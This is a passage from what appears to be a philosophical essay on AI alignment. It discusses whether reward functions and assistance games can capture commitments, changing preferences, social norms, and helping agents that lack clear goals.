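A defender can point out that the formalism is more flexible than its critics suggest. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has decided how to score whole histories, an ordinary fixed reward function can express that decision, if the state records what has happened. Keeping a promise or respecting a norm can then earn reward. This answers the complaint that rewards can't represent commitments over time, but not the one about emigration, because the score is still a single number. The proof also doesn't help anyone choose the score.

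A better reply is that much apparent change in preferences is learning. When a viewer discovers that she likes thrillers, or a hotel guest finds out how the shower works, a machine doesn't have to choose between their earlier and later preferences. It can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It fails for someone who has adapted to oppressive conditions or deliberately taken up a new way of life, because neither their old nor their new preferences are the better informed.

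The proposal about norms also relies on much of what it was meant to replace. A developer would learn what a good assistant does from people's judgements, and would still need a human model to interpret them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and they cite the paper that introduced the assistance game to support being uncertain about them. But they deny that those preferences should ultimately determine what the assistant does. They seem right about Bob, but a norm can be wrong too, and an assistant that follows one over its user's objections needs some way to detect when the norm is wrong.

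Some alignment researchers have asked whether a machine should model people as agents with goals at all. A rainforest has no single set of goals, since its plants and animals compete with one another, yet people can harm it by clearing it or help it by stopping the clearance. Gardeners help a tree by watering it and removing parasites, without first inferring its reward function. Perhaps a machine could help a person in the same way. One answer is that the gardener treats the tree as if it had aims, because she helps it do more of what it already does, which is to take up water and produce seeds. On this view, a rough model of someone's goals is enough to do her some good and avoid serious harm. But an assistant that knows only that Derek needs food and sleep can't tell whether to encourage his poetry. And the objection still fully applies to a machine that literally solves an assistance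 game with a fixed reward function, because in that game the person can never change her mind about what she wants.
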